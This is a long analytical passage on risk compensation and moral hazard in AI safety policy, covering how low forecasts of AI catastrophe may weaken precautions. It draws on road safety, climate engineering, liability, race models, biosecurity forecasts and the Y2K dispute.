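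Wilde's favourite evidence is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. Drivers had apparently expected more danger than there was and relaxed once they learned otherwise. This shows that perceived risk affects behaviour, which Peltzman would also accept, but it doesn't show that every safety measure eventually fails.

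Nobody can reliably measure the risk drivers feel or the target level it supposedly returns to, so it would be hard to test a defender's reply that drivers hold only this felt risk constant. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes describes models of the mental process as "not only unverified, they would seem to be unverifiable".

### When people compensate

The size of the offset therefore depends on the measure and the people it affects. In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund proposed that people are more likely to compensate when they notice the measure, feel that it affects them, have a motive to change their behaviour and are free to change it. The table applies these four conditions to an AI company and a member of a legislature.

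| Condition | AI developer | Legislator |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is visible | Yes. Staff build the safeguards and read the test results. | Rarely for safeguards inside a company, but often for a published forecast. |
| It is felt to work | Often. A filter that blocks dangerous requests gives results within days. | Uncertain. A legislator must take someone else's word for it. |
| There is a motive to change | Strong. An earlier release brings in revenue. | Mixed. Lighter rules please the industry, but voters may blame the legislator after an accident. |
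| The person controls the behaviour | Mostly, unless a law or contract requires a test. | Weakly. Each legislator has one vote among many. |

Like a Munich taxi driver, an AI developer has a financial reason to take more risk when safety improves, and plenty of freedom to do so. A legislator has less opportunity, although a minister who sets the budget of a government testing body has more control than the table suggests. If Hedlund's conditions apply to organisations, reassurance should increase risk-taking more in companies than in parliaments. Outside testing with fixed release criteria would give a company less control over its precautions and so reduce the offset.

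Road safety research also gives a reason to expect that companies will react little to forecasts of extinction. Evans found that drivers compensated for changes they could feel, such as better brakes, but hardly at all for devices that only made a crash less deadly. Death on the road seemed too remote to influence how they drove. A forecast for 2100 is even more remote from a company's daily work than an airbag is from everyday driving. A test result that clears next month's model for release is much more like better brakes, because it directly affects the company's work. However, companies employ people to read risk reports, so they might react to abstract numbers that a driver would ignore.

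### Why a forecast differs from a safety device

A safety device lowers the real risk before anyone changes their behaviour, whereas a forecast lowers only the perceived risk. The table below compares the two, starting from a true risk of 1%. The device should cut that risk by a fifth, and in both cases people then relax enough to add 0.05 percentage points.

| | True risk at first | If nobody changes their behaviour | After people relax |
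|---|---|---|---|
| Safety device | 1% | 0.8% | 0.85% |
| Reassuring forecast | 1% | 1% | 1.05% |

People who take more risk because they have a safety device are still safer than they were without it if they offset only part of its benefit. A reassuring forecast reduces no risk by itself, so even a slight relaxation in response leaves people in more danger. Nobody can calculate an offset for a forecast, because an offset is a share of the expected reduction in risk. A finding that people usually lose less than half of a device's benefit by taking more risk is therefore no reason to worry less about forecasts.

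A model of road safety by the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg covers this case. According to Vrolix, it distinguishes objective safety from subjective safety, meaning how safe people feel. Roads become more dangerous when subjective safety grows faster than objective safety. Painted pedestrian crossings may be an example. Bruce Herms compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. For the same number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer but did not make drivers more careful. Older people and children may also have preferred the painted crossings, which would explain part of the difference.

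When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, drivers overestimated the danger and became more careful, the opposite of the effect a reassuring forecast can have. They corrected their mistake within about a year because they drove every day and could see how many accidents there were. People who wrongly believe that an AI catastrophe is unlikely may not discover their mistake until one happens.

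People may be right to relax a precaution even if their true risk rises, because the precaution's burden may have outweighed its benefit. When a company adds a safeguard and then announces that its model is safe, the safeguard can also offset some of the risk that people add by taking less care. The announcement raises the overall risk only if people respond by adding more risk than the safeguard removed.

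### News of climate engineering

The closest policy test of this involves *climate engineering*, deliberately altering the climate to limit warming, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that news of such a technology will weaken support for cutting emissions. Since no government has cooled the planet this way, the news is like a forecast in that it can make the future seem safer before any danger has been reduced.

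Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz (2016) studied more than 650 Germans. They told some of them about cooling the climate with reflective particles, then let everyone pay for real cuts in emissions. Those who had learned about the technology paid for more cuts than the others did. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax and found that information about climate engineering did not reduce support for the tax.

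The way geoengineering is described can affect people's support for cutting emissions. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) told Americans either that it was a major solution to climate change, that it would be disastrous, or that it could make a small contribution. People who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and therefore supported cutting emissions less. Describing it as a small contribution largely avoided this effect.

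A reassuring AI forecast is more like the major solution than like the particles as Merk and colleagues presented them. The idea of spraying particles into the sky alarms many people, who may conclude that the climate must be in serious trouble if scientists are considering it. A statement that extinction is very unlikely contains no such warning. The experiments show that reassurance does not automatically weaken support for precautions, but their most encouraging results may not apply to forecasts of low AI risk.

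Fear of complacency can also do harm. Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) had groups play a game about preventing a simulated climate disaster. One player decided whether to use climate engineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The others kept contributing when climate engineering was used, but the players who controlled it expected them to stop and so avoided using it, which left everyone worse off. An official who hides an accurate forecast of low risk because the public might relax could make the same mistake.

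### "A Climb to Armageddon?"

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that even real safety measures can increase the danger from AI. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a broken bone into a fatal accident.

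They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make matters worse.

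Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They offer it as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty step. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

An example shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose AI can fail early, killing 10,000 people, or late, killing a billion, and a safety measure lowers the chance of the early failure from 50% to 25%. The table gives the expected deaths under three sets of assumptions.

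| Assumptions | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| An early failure ends AI development; otherwise the late failure is certain | 500 million | 750 million |
| The same, but the measure also halves the chance of the late failure | 500 million | 375 million |
| An early failure changes nothing, and the late failure is certain | 1 billion, plus 5,000 | 1 billion, plus 2,500 |

The measure does harm only in the first row, where it prevents the small accident that would have stopped development and does nothing about the large one. With these numbers, it must cut the chance of the late failure by more than a third to be worthwhile. Research that helps people control AI at any level of power might do that, but a filter that works on weak models and fails on strong ones might not.

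The third row shows a weakness in the second step, which judges a policy by its *first* failure, although people care about total harm. If small accidents do not lead anyone to stop, preventing them simply saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone can save a village from a terrorist who will attack a town and a city regardless. They agree that saving the village is right in that case, but doubt that anyone can be certain that an AI disaster will come later or that an early accident would not influence it.

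That doubt also weakens the first step, which requires some failure to be certain. Cappelen and colleagues defend this step by pointing out that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, that it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that it will sometimes fall behind danger even if it keeps pace on average. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but they do not make one inevitable. If the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever having a failure is below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that the possible damage keeps growing. But deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so once a failure could kill everyone, lowering its probability further is a clear gain.

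The claim that safety measures make AI more powerful is empirical, but there are no measurements in the argument for it. The claim is most plausible for techniques that also make a model more useful, because companies then have a reason to develop the model further, and less plausible for measures that limit the damage. In the climbing analogy, Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, since the climber can grab them to slow her fall.

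With chalk, the climber goes higher because her grip improves, whether or not she feels safer, so this is not quite risk compensation. But Cappelen and colleagues describe another effect that does depend on perceived safety. If AI *seems* safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems. A reassuring forecast could attract the same funding without preventing the early accidents that a real safety measure prevents.

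## Moral hazard and competition among AI developers

The idea of moral hazard, that people take less care when others bear part of the loss, comes from insurance. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in a 1963 paper on medical care that insurance works best for events outside the policyholder's control. But policyholders can make a house fire more likely by being careless, and some commit arson. Health insurers responded to similar problems by making patients pay part of each bill.

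In the insurance trade, "moral hazard" suggested bad character. Grignon, Hurley and colleagues recount in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* that the economist Mark Pauly rejected this view in 1968, arguing that an insured patient who uses more medical care is only responding to a lower price, as any rational buyer would. Managers of an AI company can likewise spend too little on safety without having bad character.

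### How much of the loss a company bears

Even without insurance, a company can leave others to bear losses it causes, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a person or company in this position *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who treats the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

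However, some judgment-proof firms may spend too much on care, as van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009) note in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*. After an accident, the victims would have taken that money anyway, so spending it on safety costs the owners less than the full amount. This discount is only as large as the chance of an accident, so it hardly matters when the risk is 1%.

No AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) puts the pandemic's cost at $16 trillion for the United States alone. A company worth $200 billion could cover 1.25% of that, and a court might not make it pay even that much. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which has drafted a bill to make developers liable without proof of negligence, argues that victims cannot prove what happened inside a company's labs. It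 also says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms.

Let *s* be the share of the loss that the developer bears. A developer that considers only its own finances replaces *L* with *s* × *L* in the earlier cost-benefit rule, so it keeps a precaution only if *p* × *r* × *s* × *L* exceeds *C*. For the $10 billion testing programme against a $10 trillion disaster, society's break-even risk was 0.5%. A developer with $200 billion bears at most 2% of the loss, so its break-even risk is at least 25%.

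| Share of the loss borne | Break-even risk | Choice at 5% | Choice at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society) | 0.5% | Keep | Keep |
| 20% | 2.5% | Keep | Drop |
| 2% | 25% | Drop | Drop |
| 0.5% | 100% | Drop | Drop |

If a forecast falls from 5% to 1%, the developer that bears 2% of the loss drops the programme either way. The developer that bears 20% keeps the programme at 5% but drops it at 1%, and society is worse off. The lower forecast causes this bad decision even though the developer understands it perfectly, because the developer ignores the 80% of the loss that it doesn't bear.

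Once a disaster costs more than a company owns, further damage doesn't affect the company's finances. A $100 trillion disaster would lower society's break-even risk to 0.05% but leave the $200 billion developer's at 25%. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) calls human extinction, the limiting case, an "extreme judgment-proof problem" because almost nobody could be held to account afterwards. The developer's owners and staff would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but their lives are a tiny part of the total loss.

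On these numbers, the saving in expected liability does not justify testing by itself. A developer must also count the customers, staff and investment it would lose, and the fines it would face, if it stopped. At a 5% risk, the programme saves the $200 billion developer $2 billion in expected liability, so it is worth keeping if dropping it would cost more than $8 billion in other ways. At 1%, the saving is $0.4 billion and the other losses must exceed $9.6 billion. At either estimate, most of the incentive to test must therefore come from outside pressure, which depends on what outsiders believe. A fall in the estimate from 5% to 1% reduces the liability saving by only $1.6 billion, but it might also persuade a regulator to stop requiring the tests, or investors to ask why the company pays for them.

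### Racing against rivals

A company that delays a model to take precautions may lose the market to a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.9, there is a 10% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

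If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*, the enmity between teams. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The expected gain and expected loss balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* = 1.8 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose a level of 0.9 and run a 10% risk of disaster, while four teams choose 0.45 and run a 55% risk.

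The most surprising result concerns information. The table applies the model's formulas to three races.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Disaster risk: nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

It is always safest for teams not to know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. But when teams are less hostile to each other, public information can be safer than private information. In the model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. In less decisive races, publishing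 tends to reduce the danger, because rivals may learn that the gap between them is too large for racing to be worthwhile.

This information is about who is ahead, whereas a reassuring forecast is about how dangerous the technology is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows the danger exactly. If two teams with *μ* = 1.8 and full enmity instead believe that cutting safety is 10% less dangerous than it is, the same balancing gives a safety level of 0.79, and the true risk of disaster rises from 10% to 21%. A small error has a large effect because it makes cutting corners seem less dangerous and winning seem more valuable. Forecasts matter here because each team in the model treats a disaster as a total loss, unlike a developer that bears 2% of the damage.

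Other companies might race whatever the forecast. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that adding competitors shifts resources towards speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose, on average, from achieving human-level AI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so it "may as well participate". Friedman quotes Elon Musk giving much the same reason for building humanoid robots and AI after years of hesitation. If someone would race even when the risk was high, a reassuring forecast cannot explain their conduct. The model could help explain why such people might sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every firm would not make any of them fall behind.

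### A race experiment with stated risks

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. They paired participants online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

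A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows how the 338 participants in the main analysis behaved and what two players could expect to earn in a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each if both always choose safe | Points each if both always choose unsafe |
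|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Even at the 90% risk level, participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, although two players who always chose it could expect only 7 points each. Unsafe development was tempting because, in a nine-round race, a single unsafe choice carried a setback risk of only 10% and was enough to beat a rival who always played safe.

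Because participants knew the risk, the experiment is a rough test of how people respond to a lower stated number. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no such difference. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, made more unsafe choices. That could be a sensible response, since at 10% unsafe development no longer reduced the players' joint earnings. The difference could also reflect who took part, because 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant effect of the risk level from the second round on.

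Rivals' behaviour had a clearer effect. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is fragile. In the regressions, the difference appears mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, and it is significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated difference is slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. A setback hurt only the player, so the experiment leaves out moral hazard.

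An earlier model of a similar race supports relaxing precautions when the risk is low. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a company that skips precautions moves faster but may lose everything. If it moves 1.5 times as fast, skipping precautions is better for all the racers when the risk of that loss is below 33%, and companies choose safety on their own when the risk is above 78%. Punishing every unsafe choice therefore does harm when the risk is low. Han and colleagues would let companies sign binding safety pledges and punish only those that break them, so a regulator wouldn't need to know the risk. The 33% threshold is far too high for real policy, though, because the model counts the racers' losses but not harm to bystanders.

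### When weak rules backfire

Rules that bind every company can stop a race, but a weak rule may be worse than none. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Both invest in safety and share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. If the law requires only the specialist to meet a minimum level of safety, the developer can cut its own effort and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

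To see how safety can fall under their formulas, suppose each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, the firms split revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
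| Developer must reach 0.6 and product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The minimum of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that. The developer is guaranteed a product with a safety level of 0.9 without doing anything, so it makes no effort. Adequate rules for both firms make the product safer and both firms richer, since each can count on the other's effort. In the full model, the firms bargain over how to split the revenue, and Laufer and colleagues find that a weak minimum still backfires under a wide range of conditions.

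A reassuring certificate might have a similar effect, although they did not model one. If customers trust a certificate with a low standard and stop asking for more, a developer gains nothing by exceeding that standard. Firms that build on the certified model may also skip their own checks. A *safe harbour*, a law that protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard, removes the legal reason to do more than the standard requires.

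A demanding safe harbour could, however, do better than ordinary liability. Shavell shows that judgment-proof parties take more care under a negligence rule, which spares anyone who took proper care, than under strict liability, which makes them pay for any harm they cause. Under strict liability, the $200 billion developer gains only from the fifth of the risk that its testing programme removes. If running the programme freed it from all liability, its break-even risk would fall from 25% to 5%. But officials who trust a low forecast may set a low standard, and companies would then have little legal reason to exceed it, even if the forecast is wrong.

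### Pressure to take care

Developers also face pressures that these models leave out. Researchers who are hard to replace can resign or refuse to work on a model, and AI companies have sometimes delayed models over safety concerns despite commercial pressure. Reputation matters too, but less for rare disasters than for everyday failures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that customers already punish companies for faulty products, while a catastrophe that harms outsiders is much less subject to market discipline. An AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, yet each company would prefer its rivals to pay to prevent it.

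Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could fill the gap by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more. But according to Shavell, insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe their care, and judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy it. For the person with $30,000, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward harm they would never have to pay for. Shavell (2005) therefore examined compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI expresses doubt that insurers can model the largest AI risks at all. According to EconoFact, some insurers exclude certain AI incidents, and most of the new AI policies cover only specific risks. Trout accepts that a useful market would need a legal mandate, ideally with one specialised insurer covering the major developers for catastrophes.

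Friedman would instead make the whole industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. If ten companies had $200 billion each, they could cover 20% of a $10 trillion loss, and the testing programme would break even for the industry at a risk of 2.5% instead of 25%. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others. Sharing losses can also create moral hazard, so Friedman suggests that the responsible company should normally use up its own money first.

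Trout's 2024 proposal would have the government cover catastrophic losses and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. If the fee equalled the expected loss, a developer would pay $500 billion at a 5% risk of a $10 trillion disaster and $100 billion at a 1% risk. A precaution that removed a fifth of the risk would cut the fee by a fifth, so the developer would weigh the full loss to society. But the fee would depend on a survey of experts, including the developers, who would save money if the estimate were too low. Trout proposes a scoring method that rewards honest answers, but an honest estimate could still be too low, which would make precautions look less valuable to every developer at once.

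## Forecasts that assume precautions will continue

A low forecast can mislead people even when it is accurate. Suppose an engineer tells a mayor that a town behind a flood wall has a 1% chance of flooding this year, and the mayor stops maintaining the wall because the risk seems so small. The 1% is the *mitigated risk*, the risk with precautions in place, and it is low because the wall is there. Without the wall, the town would face an *unmitigated risk* of 5%.

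The value of a precaution depends on the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. A wall that lowers the yearly risk of a flood from 5% to 1% prevents four floods a century on average. On higher ground, a wall might lower the risk only from 1.1% to 1% and prevent one flood in a thousand years. An engineer could truthfully report a 1% risk in both towns, although the first wall prevents 40 times as many floods. The second town's mayor may well be right to stop paying for the wall, but neither mayor can make that decision from the 1% figure alone.

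People can also make the opposite mistake and overstate the value of a new precaution by ignoring those already in place. Pumps that remove a fifth of the remaining risk would cut it by one percentage point in a town without a wall, but by only 0.2 points in a town with one. Campaigners make this mistake when they argue for further rules by citing the danger of an AI model without safeguards, even though its developer has already installed some.

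### What an overall forecast averages

Most published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are overall forecasts, which average the risk across the ways people might respond to the danger, weighted by how likely each response is. If the risk is 5% without precautions and 1% with them, a forecaster who is certain that society will take them should say 1%, and one who thinks this 75% likely should say 2%. But another forecaster might also say 2% because they think the risk is the same with or without precautions. A *conditional forecast* avoids this ambiguity by giving the risk under a stated assumption, such as that governments require testing.

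The LEAP estimates of catastrophe were conditional on the pace of AI progress but not on policy, so respondents had to guess how governments would react. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some wrote that they expected smaller "warning events" to trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists also agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. A minister who cites these respondents' low estimates to argue against new safety rules is therefore opposing something that helped make them low.

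The respondents may be right about warnings. Governments can act quickly: on 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models that Anthropic had already released. But a warning helps only if it comes before the catastrophe and officials respond to it. If a major AI-driven harm event happens by 2050, the panel gave even odds that it would happen by 2035, so a wait of more than nine years was about as likely as a shorter one.

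Companies and governments could also rely on each other to act. Respondents who expected governments to be slow to restrict AI releases argued that voluntary restraint by companies would make state action less necessary. If company managers expect regulators to step in after a warning, both companies and governments could take fewer precautions.

### When a forecast changes the precautions

Suppose the unmitigated risk of an AI disaster is 5% and full precaution removes 80% of it. A forecaster who expects full precaution announces a risk of 1%. But society takes full precaution only when the announced risk is 2% or more, and proportionally less below that. At 1% it takes half precaution, which removes 40% of the risk, so the real risk is 3%.

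| Announced risk | Precaution taken | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 5% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 4% |
| 1% | 50% | 3% |
| 1.67% | 83% | 1.67% |
| 2% | Full | 1% |
| 3% | Full | 1% |

If the announced risk is *F* per cent and *F* is below 2, the real risk is 5 − 2*F* per cent. The forecast is therefore accurate only when *F* is 5/3, or about 1.67 per cent.

A forecaster can't find this number by correcting past errors. If a forecast of 1% leads to a real risk of 3%, and the forecaster then announces 3%, the new forecast frightens society back into full precaution and the real risk falls to 1%. Starting close to the right answer doesn't help either. A forecast of 1.7% leads to a real risk of 1.6%, and if the forecaster keeps announcing the latest real risk, the next results are 1.8%, 1.4% and 2.2%.

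Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since 1954, when Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an election forecast that would still be right after voters had reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked the same about prices, which depend on suppliers' expectations and therefore on published forecasts. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both works used a theorem from topology to prove that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In the table, for example, the real risk is higher than the forecast when the announced risk is 0% and lower when it is 3%, so the two must be equal somewhere in between.

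To find the correct number, which the proof does not give, the forecaster must know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. For example, if half of society ignored forecasts and always took full precaution, the correct forecast would be 1.5% instead of 1.67%. Palacio-Vera points out that public forecasters may never have this much information.

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. If a law required full precaution when the announced risk was 2% or more and none otherwise, announcing less than 2% would lead to a real risk of 5%, and announcing 2% or more would lead to a real risk of 1%. AI companies that add a safeguard only when a risk passes a set threshold could create the same problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist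 unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

A reassuring forecast can also encourage the precautions it assumes. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, while depositors who join a bank run are trackers. A forecaster who announces a 1% risk on the assumption that companies will take precautions is also telling each company what its rivals will do. A hermit might then cut corners, but a tracker would take precautions too. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, which is how trackers behave.

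The size of the effect is also unknown. If a 1% forecast led society to drop only a tenth of its precautions, the real risk would be 1.4%.

The correct forecast is 1.67%, but announcing 2% would bring the real risk down to 1%. A forecaster who cared only about safety would therefore exaggerate, at least until people noticed and stopped listening. Publishing two conditional forecasts, 5% without precautions and 1% with them, avoids this dilemma because both remain correct however society reacts.

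### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. It asked for the probability, with and without precautions, that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The table gives the experts' medians from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

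| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA and RNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that developers keep the weights of leading models private and prevent *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It also assumes that major economies require DNA and RNA manufacturers to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. The experts expected all these measures together to eliminate about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added in the influenza scenario.

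An official who saw that 0.4% is almost the baseline and concluded that compulsory screening is unnecessary would be making the mayor's mistake. If removing all the measures took the risk from 0.4% back to 1.25%, it would cause at least 850 more expected deaths a year. The combined figure doesn't show how much of this protection comes from screening, so it can't justify keeping every measure either. If safeguards on the models provided nearly all the protection, a government might reasonably drop an expensive screening rule.

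In the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 0.4% risk with safeguards is for the influenza scenario, in which the risk started at 1.25%. Even a careful reader could think the safeguards lowered the risk from 1.5%, because the abstract gives the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% and then the fall to 0.4%.

AI already had some of the capabilities that worried the experts. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably also reached the level described in another of the study's scenarios, on long-form questions about biological threats. The experts' 0.3% baseline therefore reflected an outdated view of AI. It is less certain that the safeguards assumed in the 0.4% estimate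 are in place. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that the United States require screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), including private ones, which suggests that the law did not yet require it.

Later evidence was more reassuring. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts before a laboratory trial, and 65 of them again after the trial found that AI gave novices no significant benefit. The median estimate of the 2028 risk among those 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, under a definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The researchers had removed biological safeguards from some of the AI models, so the trial provided evidence about the unmitigated risk. The fall to 0.2% is therefore a better reason to relax precautions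 than the 0.4%, but it is small and applies to the models of mid-2025. The respondents' median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

### The year 2000 problem

After a precaution works, people may conclude from the lack of damage that it was unnecessary, an error sometimes called the *preparedness paradox*. But sometimes they are right that the danger was small, as the dispute over the year 2000 computer problem shows. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. Governments and companies spent up to $500 billion checking and replacing systems. As the date approached, officials gave a mitigated forecast, announcing that only minor disruptions were likely because of this work.

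Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. According to USINFO (2000), the White House Y2K coordinator, John Koskinen, said this showed that the repairs had succeeded, not that the problem had been trivial. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), likewise judged that the United States had needed to spend the estimated $100 billion it spent on the problem.

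The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger before 2000, thought most of the money spent on Y2K preparations had been wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), he compared countries that had prepared thoroughly with those that had not. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also had few problems. Quiggin argued that most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, except in a few systems that had to run without interruption.

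The Senate committee gave several explanations for why unprepared countries did well. These countries had made many repairs in the last two months, copied solutions from countries that started earlier, or turned back their computers' clocks. Some organisations also switched to manual operation. Quiggin replied that if copying late was so cheap and effective, Australia should have done it too.

The committee's own figures partly support Quiggin. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) also reports that fewer of these chips were vulnerable than people had feared, and describes a conference whose participants were surprised by how few disruptions there had been. The new estimate was a good reason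 to spend less on repairing chips, because it measured the risk without repairs, but by then most organisations had little time left to save money.

Repairs probably prevented many faults in large, old computer systems, but the risk of a national disaster without them was much lower than the warnings implied. Both sides were defending positions they had taken before 2000, and Quiggin later observed in *Y2K* that almost no serious peer-reviewed research had compared the costs and benefits. Managers also had little reason to question the repairs, since they would be blamed for any failure if they advised waiting but could credit the repairs for a quiet New Year whether or not they had mattered.

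### Ginsburg's umbrella

In 2013 the US Supreme Court faced a similar question about the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which had reduced discrimination. The Act made places with a history of racial discrimination get federal permission, called preclearance, before changing their voting rules. According to the National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder*, Congress used a formula to decide which places needed preclearance. The Court struck down the formula because its old data no longer reflected current conditions. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2013) wrote in *Shelby County v. Holder* that abandoning preclearance while it still worked was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

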